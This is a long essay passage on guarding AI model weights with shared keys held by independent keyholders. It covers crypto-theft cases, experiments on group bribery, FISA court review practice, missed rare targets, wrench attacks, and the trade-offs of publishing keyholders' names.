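The Ronin network moved cryptocurrency for players of Axie Infinity, an online game made by Sky Mavis. A withdrawal needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran another.

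In November 2021 Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf to help it cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so Sky Mavis could still produce five of the nine signatures. In March 2022 thieves who had broken into Sky Mavis used all five to take cryptocurrency worth about $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a customer couldn't make a withdrawal. American investigators blamed hackers working for North Korea.

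None of the validators' owners had colluded with the thieves, and Axie DAO had lent its signature for an ordinary reason. The root key's crypto officers similarly sent their metal keys to the operator's staff during the pandemic. A custodian of model weights might let the company's security office look after its device over a holiday. A scheme should forbid such loans or make them expire automatically, and someone outside the company should regularly check who can actually use each share.

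Even without the loan, Sky Mavis needed only one outside signature. After the theft, it raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, so anyone controlling its four validators would need four others.

### Whether two people are more honest than one

Companies and governments often require a second person's approval to prevent corruption, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Laboratory experiments support this rule less than one might expect.

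Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of people roll dice in private. The first person rolled and reported a number, and the second heard it before rolling and reporting their own. If the numbers matched, each person earned that many euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match one time in six. The pairs reported matches far more often than that, and 48% more often than people who rolled and reported alone. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

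Bribery experiments are closer to a keyholder's situation. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 people in Munich play either a briber or an official. The briber could send money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it could then do the briber a favour that cost the official a little and other participants or a charity a lot. The same people played together for ten rounds.

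In some groups a single official decided, while in others two officials had to agree. If the two disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the deal failed. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who had to split it. If two officials had each agreed 25% of the time independently, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded.

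Schikora attributes the difference to how the pairs reasoned. They were better at working out that returning a favour would bring more bribes in later rounds, and arguments about profit displaced concern for others in their messages.

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found more corruption among groups than individuals, both in offering and in taking bribes. The data, published as *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), cover 504 students in Germany and China.

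Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch got a different result. They required two bribers to agree before paying an official and did not let the bribers communicate. Adding the second briber made no difference when people played the game once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student paper from the University of Passau, tested whether communication explains the disagreement. A bribe worked only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes with or without the chat. Both officials accepted 41% of the time after chatting and 25% of the time without it, and 25% is about what independent decisions would produce. The chat therefore seems to have helped officials coordinate without making them more willing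 to take bribes. Bribers also offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat. This is weak evidence, since the 177 participants played for snacks and the harm to society consisted of tearing up blank paper.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), the largest review, is a meta-analysis of 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 people. On a scale where 0 is honesty and 100 is the most profitable lie available, groups averaged about 36. Dishonesty spread within pairs. In the dice game, when the first player claimed a six in every round, 68% of second players reported a match every time, compared with 26% of other second players. Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two.

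Groups lied less when their lies harmed other participants or a charity, although the reduction was clear only in tasks where members reported at the same time. They also lied much less in field experiments than in laboratory ones.

These experiments undermine the assumption that adding a second person reliably prevents corruption, particularly if the two can talk privately and expect to deal with the same briber again. They don't show how carefully chosen keyholders would behave. The tasks in the meta-analysis carried no risk of detection or punishment, and groups could gain at most about $50. Releasing a dangerous model is also much worse than lying about dice.

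### Tracing, renewing and logging shares

Cryptographers have looked for ways to catch a keyholder who sells a share. In 2021 Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing, which aims to produce evidence against the seller that would stand up in court. They assumed that a careful seller would hand over a program that uses the share without revealing it, rather than the share itself.

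Suppose that, in the toy scheme with the key 17 and the shares (1, 22), (2, 27) and (3, 32), a keyholder sells a program with their own share hidden inside. The program takes one more share as input and prints the key. An investigator who obtains the program enters (1, 22) and gets 17. She then enters a false share, (1, 23). The program prints 19 if it contains the second person's share and 18.5 if it contains the third person's, so the result identifies the seller.

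In 2024 Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published much more efficient methods, including one for Shamir's scheme. The shares are only twice as long as the secret, and the investigator doesn't need to know how the sellers built the program.

Tracing, however, works only when fewer keyholders than the quorum have sold their shares. A full quorum can rebuild the key and hand it over, and the key is the same number whoever rebuilt it, so it can't be used to identify them. The investigator also has to obtain the program. Tracing could therefore deter a keyholder from selling to a stranger who might be an undercover investigator, but it would do little against four keyholders working with the chief executive.

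Periodically renewing the shares guards against someone who collects them slowly. Amir Herzberg and colleagues described the method in 1995. The keyholders add random amounts to their shares that leave the key unchanged. In the toy scheme, they could add 3, 6 and 9, giving (1, 25), (2, 33) and (3, 41), which still recover 17. A thief who bought the first person's share before the renewal and the second person's after it would combine (1, 22) with (2, 33) and get 11 instead of 17.

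After a company renews the key shares, keyholders who kept their old ones could still combine enough of them to recover the key. Nobody can verify that keyholders have erased their old shares, so a company that suspects collusion should re-encrypt the weights under a new key, as it should when a keyholder leaves.

With threshold cryptography, each key share can stay inside a device that never reveals it, which makes it much harder for keyholders to secretly rebuild the key. If every use were also recorded in a log sent to all the keyholders, conspirators would have to break into several devices or leave a record. A waiting period before exports would give the other keyholders time to read the log entry and object.

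The log would show who approved a request but not why. Four bribed keyholders could approve an export described as a security test, and their entries would look like those for a legitimate request. Someone independent would have to compare the stated purpose with what happened to the exported copy.

### How large a reward would have to be

Keyholders who receive an improper offer are the best source of evidence about it. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses how to make such people report. In its model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor, who sometimes obtains proof that the worker's job was easier than the worker claims. If the owner never sees the proof, the worker keeps some undeserved pay, say $10,000.

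The worker would pay the supervisor up to $10,000 to hide the proof. Tirole calls such a secret bargain a side-contract. To prevent it, the owner must offer the supervisor at least $10,000 for producing the proof, because the worker can't profitably offer more.

If keyholders can claim a reward by reporting a bribe offer with proof, a briber has to outbid that reward for each keyholder who needs a bribe. Suppose illicit access is worth $4 billion to a chief executive who needs four keyholders. Each would want a bribe at least as large as the reward, so a reward of just over $1 billion would make the four bribes cost more than the access is worth. If six keyholders were needed, a reward of about $670 million would be enough. But if three keyholders in the four-keyholder case already supported the chief executive, only one would need a bribe, and the reward would have to exceed $4 billion.

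These sums are far larger than usual. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid one whistleblower nearly $279 million, its largest award at the time. A company valued at $1.5 trillion could still promise $1 billion, less than 0.1% of its value, and would pay only if someone reported a genuine offer. An outside trustee would have to hold the money, because the company's leaders might otherwise refuse to pay someone who had accused them.

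A reward that large could tempt a keyholder and an accomplice to stage a bribe and share the $1 billion, a risk that Tirole excludes by assuming that a supervisor can hide proof but not invent it. The trustee should therefore pay only after a court or an independent panel has confirmed that the bribe offer was real, although a long wait makes the reward less attractive.

In practice a smaller reward may be enough, because a bribe is worth less to the recipient than its face value. A keyholder can't openly spend $100 million of unexplained money and may go to prison for taking it. If that makes the bribe worth only $30 million to her, a lawful reward slightly above $30 million would be worth more. Tirole also assumes that the parties keep their secret bargain, but a chief executive who already has the key has little reason to pay what he promised. Keyholders would therefore want the money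 in advance, and a large transfer at that point might attract attention.

The briber must also approach several people without knowing who will report him. If each of four keyholders has a 30% chance of reporting, independently of the others, there is a 24% chance that none does. A reward for reporting could therefore deter him even if it is too small to tempt every keyholder.

Leib suggests forgiving people who report wrongdoing they took part in. Under such a rule, a keyholder who had accepted a bribe could still expose the others, so the briber would have to worry about every accomplice for years.

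Financial rewards can't prevent collusion in the hardest cases. A leader who expects a model to give him control of a government may value access to it far more than any sum a company could promise. Keyholders who act from conviction may not want a reward at all.

### Keyholders who are strangers to one another

A company can make conspiracies harder to start by choosing keyholders from different employers, countries and professional circles. Suggesting a conspiracy to a stranger is riskier than suggesting it to an old colleague, and people with different careers are less likely to share a conviction that would lead them to break the rules together. However, few people are able to judge requests, and many of them have worked together or attend the same conferences. Spreading keyholders across countries also makes it harder for any one police force to investigate payments to them.

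Screening keyholders for their tendency to follow rules may also help. In one study covered by Leib and colleagues, Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu sorted people beforehand into rule followers and rule breakers. Pairs of followers scored about 16 on the dishonesty scale, and pairs of breakers about 41. As with other screening, the company's leaders shouldn't run the test themselves.

Keyholders should be able to talk to one another, because one of them may notice a false explanation that the others have missed. They could discuss requests on a recorded channel open to the whole panel, then submit their decisions separately, with all answers hidden until everyone has replied or the deadline has passed. Two determined keyholders could still meet secretly, but they would no longer have an innocent reason to discuss a request in private.

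## Keyholders who judge and keyholders who only check the procedure

A keyholder who takes no bribes and conspires with nobody can still approve a harmful request in good faith. How easily that happens depends partly on what the company asks keyholders to do. It can ask them only to check that a request followed the rules, meaning that the right person made it, in the right form and after the required delay. The volunteers who guard the internet's root key have this kind of role. Or the company can ask keyholders to judge whether it should have the access at all, much as a director has to judge a merger before voting on it.

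### How each job can fail

Checking only the procedure is quick, and leaders know in advance which requests will pass. They also can't complain that a keyholder has put her opinions above theirs. But a checker has to approve any request that is formally correct. A chief executive who wants an unrestricted model for his own purposes could lie about his reason on an otherwise accurate form, and the checker would have no duty to question it. Rules also cover only the dangers their authors thought of, and those authors may be the company's leaders.

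A keyholder who judges requests could refuse this one, but only if she had the expertise to understand it, time to investigate, and a source of information other than the person asking. She would also be making company policy. If she opposes selling AI to armed forces and refuses every request to retrain a model for a defence ministry, she may be right, but she has decided a question that the board or elected politicians would expect to settle.

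A company can limit this power by asking keyholders to judge facts and leaving strategy to the board. Keyholders would check whether the stated reason for a request is true and whether it requires the access requested. A keyholder could refuse a "routine security test" that doesn't need a full copy of the weights, whatever she thinks of the company's customers. Some requests will honestly state a harmful purpose, so the company should also list in advance the purposes for which keyholders must refuse access, such as concealing a model's abilities from the board.

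### The Bybit theft

Even simple checking fails if keyholders can't see what they are approving. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet at the exchange Bybit that required several people's signatures. The signers, who included the chief executive, believed they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, because the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed the transaction. Their signatures instead authorised a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

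In the Ronin theft, the thieves signed with the keys themselves. At Bybit, the rightful signers approved the transaction, and a larger quorum would have helped little if everyone relied on the same misleading display. A keyholder's device should therefore independently determine what an approval will do and show it in plain words, such as "copies the full model to unapproved machines". The device should come from someone other than the AI company, and different constituencies could use devices from different makers.

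### How often do people with a veto use it?

People with the authority to judge often approve almost everything. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read a year's board minutes from each of about ten companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Management presented a single option on 99% of the issues, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive about 3% of the time. The boards were still active. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, and in 63% of meetings they made such a request, took an initiative of their own or didn't vote with the chief executive at least once.

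Disagreement may be rare because managers drop proposals they expect the board to reject, or because minutes leave out quarrels. Being given a single option is more worrying for keyholders, because someone who can only accept or reject one proposal will find rejection hard to defend in an emergency. A company could require every request to include a smaller alternative, such as running the model on approved machines instead of copying it.

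The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a closer parallel, because it decides individual requests in secret and usually hears only from the government. Critics have called it a rubber stamp. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, changing eight. But the courts' administrative office also counts drafts that the government abandoned or altered after hearing the judge's concerns. By its count, which includes physical searches, the government proposed 257 applications, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely. The court therefore changed or refused 3% of requests by the first count and 39% by the second.

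In his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, Reggie Walton, then the FISA court's presiding judge, described how the revisions come about (Walton, 2013). The government normally submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff questions officials by telephone and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses. The judge reads both and indicates what he or she would approve, and the government can then add facts, narrow or drop the request, or ask for a hearing. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, though Walton acknowledged that deciding which changes were substantial, and who had caused them, could be a judgement call. James Boasberg, who later served on the court, said judges require the government to modify about 20% of requests, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not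 rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

These revisions are good evidence against the charge that nobody reads the applications, but they don't show that the court can detect a misleading one. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to watch Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump, all of which the court had approved. The court's lawyers could question the government about the information it gave them, but they had no easy way to discover omissions.

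A company that publishes its keyholders' approval rate should therefore also publish how many requests the keyholders narrowed and how many the company's leadership withdrew. A 99% approval rate suggests careful review if many requests were revised first, and approval out of habit if none were.

### Looking for something that almost never appears

Habit may affect what a keyholder notices as well as what she is willing to refuse. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, lists similar results for driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

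Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

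Improper requests should be even rarer than weapons in luggage, and a keyholder who has read 300 honest explanations will probably expect the next one to be honest too. Reading a request differs from scanning a picture, though, and a keyholder may handle only a few requests a week. People who miss a target in a picture sometimes realise it a moment later, so a system could delay each approval for ten minutes and let the keyholder withdraw it during that time.

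### When the company's own models make the case

Leadership could also use its AI systems to persuade a keyholder. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. They measured how far each conversation moved people's views on British policy questions on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

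Volume seems to explain most of the difference. The AI systems replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

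The experts in these experiments did the persuading, and their audience was paid online participants with little at stake, so the results don't show how a trained and suspicious keyholder would respond. The AI systems' lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, but a keyholder who was persuaded only briefly could still approve a copy in that time.

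Based on the experiments, a company could take the simple precaution of limiting each request to one page and ten factual claims, each with a source, and requiring a named employee to answer questions by telephone. Keyholders who want an AI system to help them check the claims should use one from another developer, because the company's leadership could have influenced the company's own system.

### A request at 1.40 in the morning

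Suppose a company's head of security asks the keyholders at 1.40 a.m. for a copy of the weights with the safeguards removed, and needs it by 4 a.m. According to the request, criminals are using a stolen customer account to attack hospitals with the model's help. The company's main machines may be compromised, so engineers want to run the copy on separate machines to find out how the criminals got past the safeguards.

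A keyholder who only checks would confirm the signature and the emergency code, then approve. If the rules impose a delay of several days on every export, she would refuse without considering the hospitals at all. A keyholder who judges would need the following:

| What she needs to see | From whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Which files the approval would send to which machines | Her own signing device | 1.45 |
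| Confirmation that the head of security made the request | The head of security, on a number she already has | 1.55 |
| Evidence that the attack is happening | An affected hospital or the national cyber security agency | 2.30 |
| Whether a smaller step would work | Her technical adviser, after inspecting the systems | 3.00 |
| Who could use the copy, and how the company would destroy it | The engineer in charge of the separate machines | 3.15 |
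| What harm a delay until morning would cause | The adviser and the hospital or agency | 3.30 |

She would have half an hour left to confer with the other keyholders and decide. Her adviser would probably point out that the company can close the stolen account at once, without copying anything. Engineers could then study the attack with an unrestricted model on approved machines that the adviser had checked, with full logging and a 24-hour limit. She should refuse the export and invite the company to request this more limited access instead.

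The emergency in this example may be real, because leaders who want a copy could wait for a genuine attack and use it as their reason. The keyholder therefore has to confirm the attack and also judge whether it makes this copy necessary.

### Advisers and written reasons

Few keyholders could work through that list alone at night. The surveillance court's staff lawyers do similar work for its judges, and the court keeps their analyses so that a judge considering a renewal can see earlier doubts. The court can also appoint outside advisers. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven such appointments in 2024, filled by five people. Keyholders need advisers too, but if they all relied on the same one, that person's mistake would mislead the whole panel. Each constituency should therefore have its own adviser for the most dangerous requests.

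Keyholders should write reasons for approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals require an explanation, a tired keyholder has an incentive to approve. In the surveillance court's ordinary cases, a judge who denies a final application must state reasons, while a judge who approves one can sign the order the government drafted. Two or three sentences would be enough for most requests, if they name the evidence the keyholder relied on and who supplied it.

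Evidence from China suggests that a public record of individual decisions encourages dissent. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) compared the votes of independent directors on the same boards between 2004 and 2012. Directors who were earlier in their careers or had more reputation to protect were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. Dissent improved the companies' governance mainly because investors, lenders and regulators learned from it and reacted. They could not do so if a keyholder's decisions stayed secret forever.

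Fear of punishment may also make keyholders more willing to refuse requests. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese independent directors became more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised someone in their network for negligence. A scheme that penalised only wrongful refusals would have the opposite effect.

### Planted test requests

Airports in many countries project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell screeners afterwards which ones were tests. Fake requests, already suggested for custodians, would test any keyholder in a similar way. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Half of the students saw 50 extra test images scattered among 250 real ones, and the other half saw the test images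 in a single batch. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without tests, and false alarms stayed rare.

Further experiments showed that the tests helped mainly with targets that closely resembled them. A keyholder who receives only clumsy forgeries might therefore learn to spot only those. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, which would require many tests. In the students' version with scattered tests, the share of images containing a target rose from 10% to 25%. If a panel handled 200 requests a year and one was improper, it would need about 65 tests a year to reach 25%, and keyholders would soon resent them.

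Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted tests did not improve detection over having two people examine each scan.

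Even a few tests could identify a seriously careless keyholder. Someone who approves half of all improper requests has a 97% chance of failing at least one of five tests, while someone who approves one in ten has a 41% chance. A single failure is therefore a reason for more training, not dismissal. An approved test should unlock only a dummy file. The outsider who writes the tests should deposit a sealed copy of each with a neutral body beforehand, as proof of which requests were tests.

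### Refusing by default

A request should fail if the deadline passes without enough approvals, or if keyholders can't verify the reason given for the request. They can reverse a refusal an hour later, but they can't take back a copy of the weights. Suppose delaying an honest request costs $10 million and granting a dishonest one causes $5 billion in harm. Refusal is then the better choice unless the keyholder is more than 99.8% sure the request is honest.

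These calculations depend on the harm being irreversible. A keyholder who refuses a harmless software update because its paperwork is incomplete delays the update and prevents almost no harm. Default refusal should therefore be strictest for exports. The surveillance court exempts emergencies from its seven-day notice requirement, and officials may sometimes begin surveillance before applying for approval. A judge who then disagrees can order them to stop and restrict the use of what they collected. Keyholders asked to approve an export after it had happened would have no comparable remedy.

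### Approving a class of uses

When requests are too numerous to judge one at a time, keyholders can approve rules for a whole class of them. The surveillance court does this for surveillance of foreigners abroad, a programme that targeted nearly 270,000 people in 2023 by the government's estimate. Officials submit their procedures for choosing targets and handling Americans' information, and a judge decides whether those procedures are lawful but does not approve each target.

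The court examines these submissions more thoroughly than ordinary applications. According to Walton, the government typically sent a draft about a month early, several staff lawyers reviewed it, and the judge had to write an opinion even when approving the submission. Since April 2024 the court has also had to appoint an outside adviser, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

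A one-month approval for safety experiments could similarly name 12 researchers and one model. Leaders could still misuse it by describing other work as testing, so someone independent should examine a random sample of the sessions. If leaders misuse the approval in five sessions and the sample covers 20% of all sessions, there is a 67% chance that it includes at least one misuse, although the examiner still has to recognise it. Keyholders should see the results before renewing the approval.

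## Should the keyholders be publicly known?

An AI company could publish its keyholders' names, as IANA does with the names and countries of the volunteers who help guard the internet's root key. Keeping the names confidential would make it harder to threaten keyholders and their families, but outsiders couldn't check whether the keyholders were independent of the company's leaders.

### What outsiders can do with the names

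Not For Private Gain noticed that two of the OpenAI Foundation's new directors ran companies that OpenAI featured as customers, which it could not have done if the directors had been anonymous. In 1992 Peru's government began trying terrorism cases before judges who hid their names and faces. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights condemned one such trial in 1999, partly because the defendants could not assess judges they couldn't identify.

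Publishing the keyholders' names also makes it harder to replace them secretly, the way General Growth Properties replaced its independent managers. If an AI company had to announce every change of keyholder, journalists could ask why someone had left a week after refusing a request. Employees would also know whom to warn if they learned that a request was dishonest.

But publishing the keyholders' names would also tell lobbyists whom to approach. A large customer or a defence ministry could press keyholders to approve a request, and campaigners could press them to refuse. Requiring keyholders to record every approach would help with lobbying, but threats are harder to deal with.

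### Kidnappers and cryptocurrency

On the night of 21 January 2025, a gang kidnapped David Balland and his partner from their home in central France. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and sent a video of it to another co-founder, Éric Larchevêque, with a demand for €10 million, according to Cryptoast's *Le dernier membre de l'organisation criminelle ayant enlevé David Balland* (2026). Police freed Balland the next day and soon found his partner tied up in a vehicle. The kidnappers used Balland to pressure a colleague, so they didn't have to rely on what Balland could pay himself. Criminals could similarly seize one keyholder to make the others approve a request.

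Security researchers call such crimes wrench attacks, after a cartoon in which criminals threaten someone with a $5 wrench instead of trying to break the code. The Block's *A record year for wrench attacks* (2025) reports that the researcher Jameson Lopp counted about 70 that year and the analytics firm TRM Labs about 60. The security firm CertiK (2026) recorded 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Of the 52, 20 were home invasions, compared with one of the 39.

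The true numbers are probably much higher. CertiK verified 33 attacks in France in the first half of 2026, while the country's interior minister counted 77 incidents. In *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues interviewed victims and experts who described 11 attacks, only two of which had been reported to the police. Some of the recent increase could therefore come from better reporting. CertiK also sells protection against these attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger.

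Ordekian and colleagues found 105 attacks in news reports up to October 2023, and 27 of the victims were cryptocurrency professionals or public figures. These counts don't show how much being well known adds to the risk, because nobody knows how many well-known cryptocurrency holders there are. The reports also often didn't explain how the attackers had chosen their victims.

In some cases, criminals have looked for names and addresses. French authorities allege that a tax employee sold them details of cryptocurrency investors. In Paris, a caretaker saw strangers studying her building's list of residents a few weeks before four men arrived in January 2026 with knives, balaclavas and tape. According to Cryptoast's *Enlèvement crypto* (2026), they had come for a couple well known in the cryptocurrency business, who have since moved to the United States. Criminals also target cryptocurrency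 holders' relatives, who were the targets in over 40% of French incidents in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026).

Ordinary robbers have less reason to attack a keyholder for model weights than to attack a cryptocurrency owner, who can often be frightened into making an irreversible payment. A keyholder can give only a single approval, and the robbers would still lack the encrypted file. A foreign intelligence service with an agent inside the company is a more plausible attacker. Robbers may still attack a keyholder if they misunderstand the scheme.

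### Threats against judges

Judges are a closer comparison for keyholders than cryptocurrency owners are, because people who threaten judges often want to change or punish a decision. ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026) describes a federal judge who considered ruling differently because hostility might endanger the judge's family. The judge agonised for nearly an hour, then ruled as the law required. The account comes from Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026), which drew on interviews with 34 of the country's roughly 2,700 federal judges. The account shows that fear can enter a judge's reasoning, but not how often it changes a ruling, since a judge who had given in would be unlikely to admit it.

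Statistics on threats to federal judges conflict. The agency that administers the federal courts reported a 57% rise in serious security incidents in the year to September 2025. But the US Marshals Service, which protects the judges, assessed 807 threats in 2025, down from 1,362 in 2022, according to CNN's *Judges Targeted Fast Facts* (2026). The two agencies may be counting different things.

Every federal judge's name is public, but only a few judges seem to face serious danger. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Report Increased Security Needs Due to Rising Threats* (2026), 93 judges, about 3% of the total, needed extra security in May 2026 because of high-profile cases, up from 67 in April 2025. An unpopular ruling therefore seems to put a judge at more risk than having a public name does. An AI company could publish its keyholders' names but wait several months before disclosing how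 each voted on a request.

The danger may also discourage good candidates. John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle, said in CBS News' *Inside the surge of threats against public officials* (2026) that someone in their 30s or 40s with young children would have to consider possible violence before becoming a judge. If only people without dependants agreed to be keyholders, the company would have fewer experts to choose from.

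Governments can pressure named decision-makers without violence. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. He later said American companies had closed his accounts. A government that wanted a model's weights could similarly sanction a keyholder in another country.

### Anonymous juries

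American judges sometimes keep jurors anonymous to protect them. At the 1977 trial of Leroy Barnes, a New York drug dealer, the judge withheld the jurors' names and addresses from the lawyers and defendants as well as the public.

Anonymity may make people more willing to reach a decision that somebody powerful will resent. In 1998, D. Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham compared anonymous and identifiable mock juries of students judging a fellow student accused of selling drugs. When the evidence was strong, anonymous juries convicted 70% of the time and identifiable ones 40%. Anonymous keyholders might find it easier to refuse a chief executive. However, the anonymous juries also chose the harshest punishment more often, so anonymity could make keyholders less careful about the consequences.

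A keyholder whose name is secret could still offer to sell their key share, and outsiders would have less chance of noticing suspicious connections. An anonymous jury acquitted the mafia boss John Gotti in 1987, and investigators later discovered that one juror, George Pape, had reached Gotti's associates through a friend and sold his vote for $60,000.

### What leadership would still know

At Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York in 2024, the judge kept the jurors' names from the public, but Trump and his lawyers knew them. Similarly, the company's leaders would usually know the names of confidential keyholders, because the company has to send them requests and may also appoint and pay them.

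If the company's leaders know who the keyholders are, confidentiality would keep a keyholder's identity from journalists and stockholders, but the chief executive could still call her at home or offer her husband a job. Unlike jurors, who work under a judge in a trial the public can follow, a confidential keyholder would have nobody looking out for her, and a secrecy agreement might forbid her to complain. Any such agreement should let her identify herself publicly if the leaders put improper pressure on her.

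Hiding the keyholders' names could even conceal that the panel was a sham. If a company announced that it had seven independent keyholders without naming them, outsiders couldn't tell whether four of them worked for the chief executive's lawyer.

### Hiding the names from leadership too

Cryptographers have worked out how a group can hold a secret without anyone having a list of its members. In 2020 Fabrice Benhamouda, Craig Gentry and colleagues published such a method for large blockchain networks. A lottery picks nominators from a pool, and each nominator secretly chooses one member of the next committee and posts an encryption key for that member without naming them. The outgoing committee then encrypts its shares of the secret with the posted keys, without learning who will receive them. A corrupt nominator can choose an accomplice, so the method is safe only if a large majority of the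 pool is honest.

A company could vet everyone in the pool before the lottery, but conflicts of interest also arise later, for instance when a keyholder changes jobs. Since nobody would know which members were active keyholders, the company would have to keep checking all of them.

A keyholder who has to make informed judgments about requests is harder to keep anonymous. She has to question engineers, telephone the head of security and send an adviser to inspect machines, and any of these could reveal who she is. Leaders could also identify her by giving each member of the pool a slightly different explanation and seeing which version her questions referred to. An outside office could prevent this by sending everyone the same documents and passing on questions without names. But then the whole pool would read about every request, which makes a leak more likely, and the extra step could cause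 delays in an emergency.

Employees would find it especially hard to stay hidden, because their employer can monitor their computers and colleagues may notice who leaves a meeting whenever a request arrives. Keeping keyholders' identities secret from leadership is therefore more practical when the keyholders only check the procedure and have few questions.

### Between publicity and secrecy

A company could disclose some information about its keyholders and keep the rest confidential:

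| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only a court or regulator knows the names | Whether an official has looked for conflicts of interest | The list may leak, or officials may pressure keyholders themselves |
| The pool is public, but the draw is secret | Conflicts of interest across the whole pool | More families are exposed |
| The company publishes names after service | Past conflicts and decisions | Outsiders learn of problems too late to stop a bad approval |
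| The company names institutions but not individuals | Who owns and pays each institution | Outsiders can't assess the person who decides |

A court or regulator can examine bank records and family ties that journalists never see. But the French tax employee's alleged sales show how an official list can help attackers. One interviewee told Ordekian and colleagues that the identity records that cryptocurrency exchanges must collect create "a shopping list for criminals". A list of seven keyholders would be easier to guard than millions of tax files, and the court could keep it on paper.

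Drawing keyholders secretly from a public pool makes bribery much riskier for the briber. Suppose a pool has 60 members, seven of them active, and access requires four approvals. A briber approaching members in random order would have to try about 30, on average, to reach four active keyholders. If each member had an independent 30% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none of the 30 would report it is about 0.002%. If the briber already knew the names of four keyholders and approached only them, that chance would be 24%. Leadership could narrow the search if it worked out who was active.

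The secret draw offers less protection against violence, because attackers may not care whether they have the right person. In 1987, hitmen hired to kill a New York prosecutor killed his father by mistake, according to CNN. With a pool of 60 members, 60 families would have to take precautions, even though only seven members held a share.

Courts have also published names after a delay. In April 2021, a jury convicted the former police officer Derek Chauvin of murdering George Floyd, and the judge kept the jurors' names secret until November. Keyholders may serve for seven years, however, so if their names were published only when their terms ended, a conflict of interest in the first year could stay hidden for six more.

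Naming only the institution suits a custodian such as a trust company, which can guard its offices and rotate the staff who handle requests. The custodian then can't publish much about those staff, because details could identify them even without their names. At Trump's trial, one juror asked to leave after press reports gave enough detail for people she knew to recognise her. Directors and mission trustees are already public figures, so a company could at most hide which of them held key shares.

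The choice depends mainly on whom the company fears. If the main danger is its own leadership, publishing the names is usually better, since leaders will probably know them anyway. A company more worried about a foreign government has good reason to name only institutions. A company that publishes names can still keep the keyholders' addresses, device locations and on-call rota secret.

### Making coercion less useful

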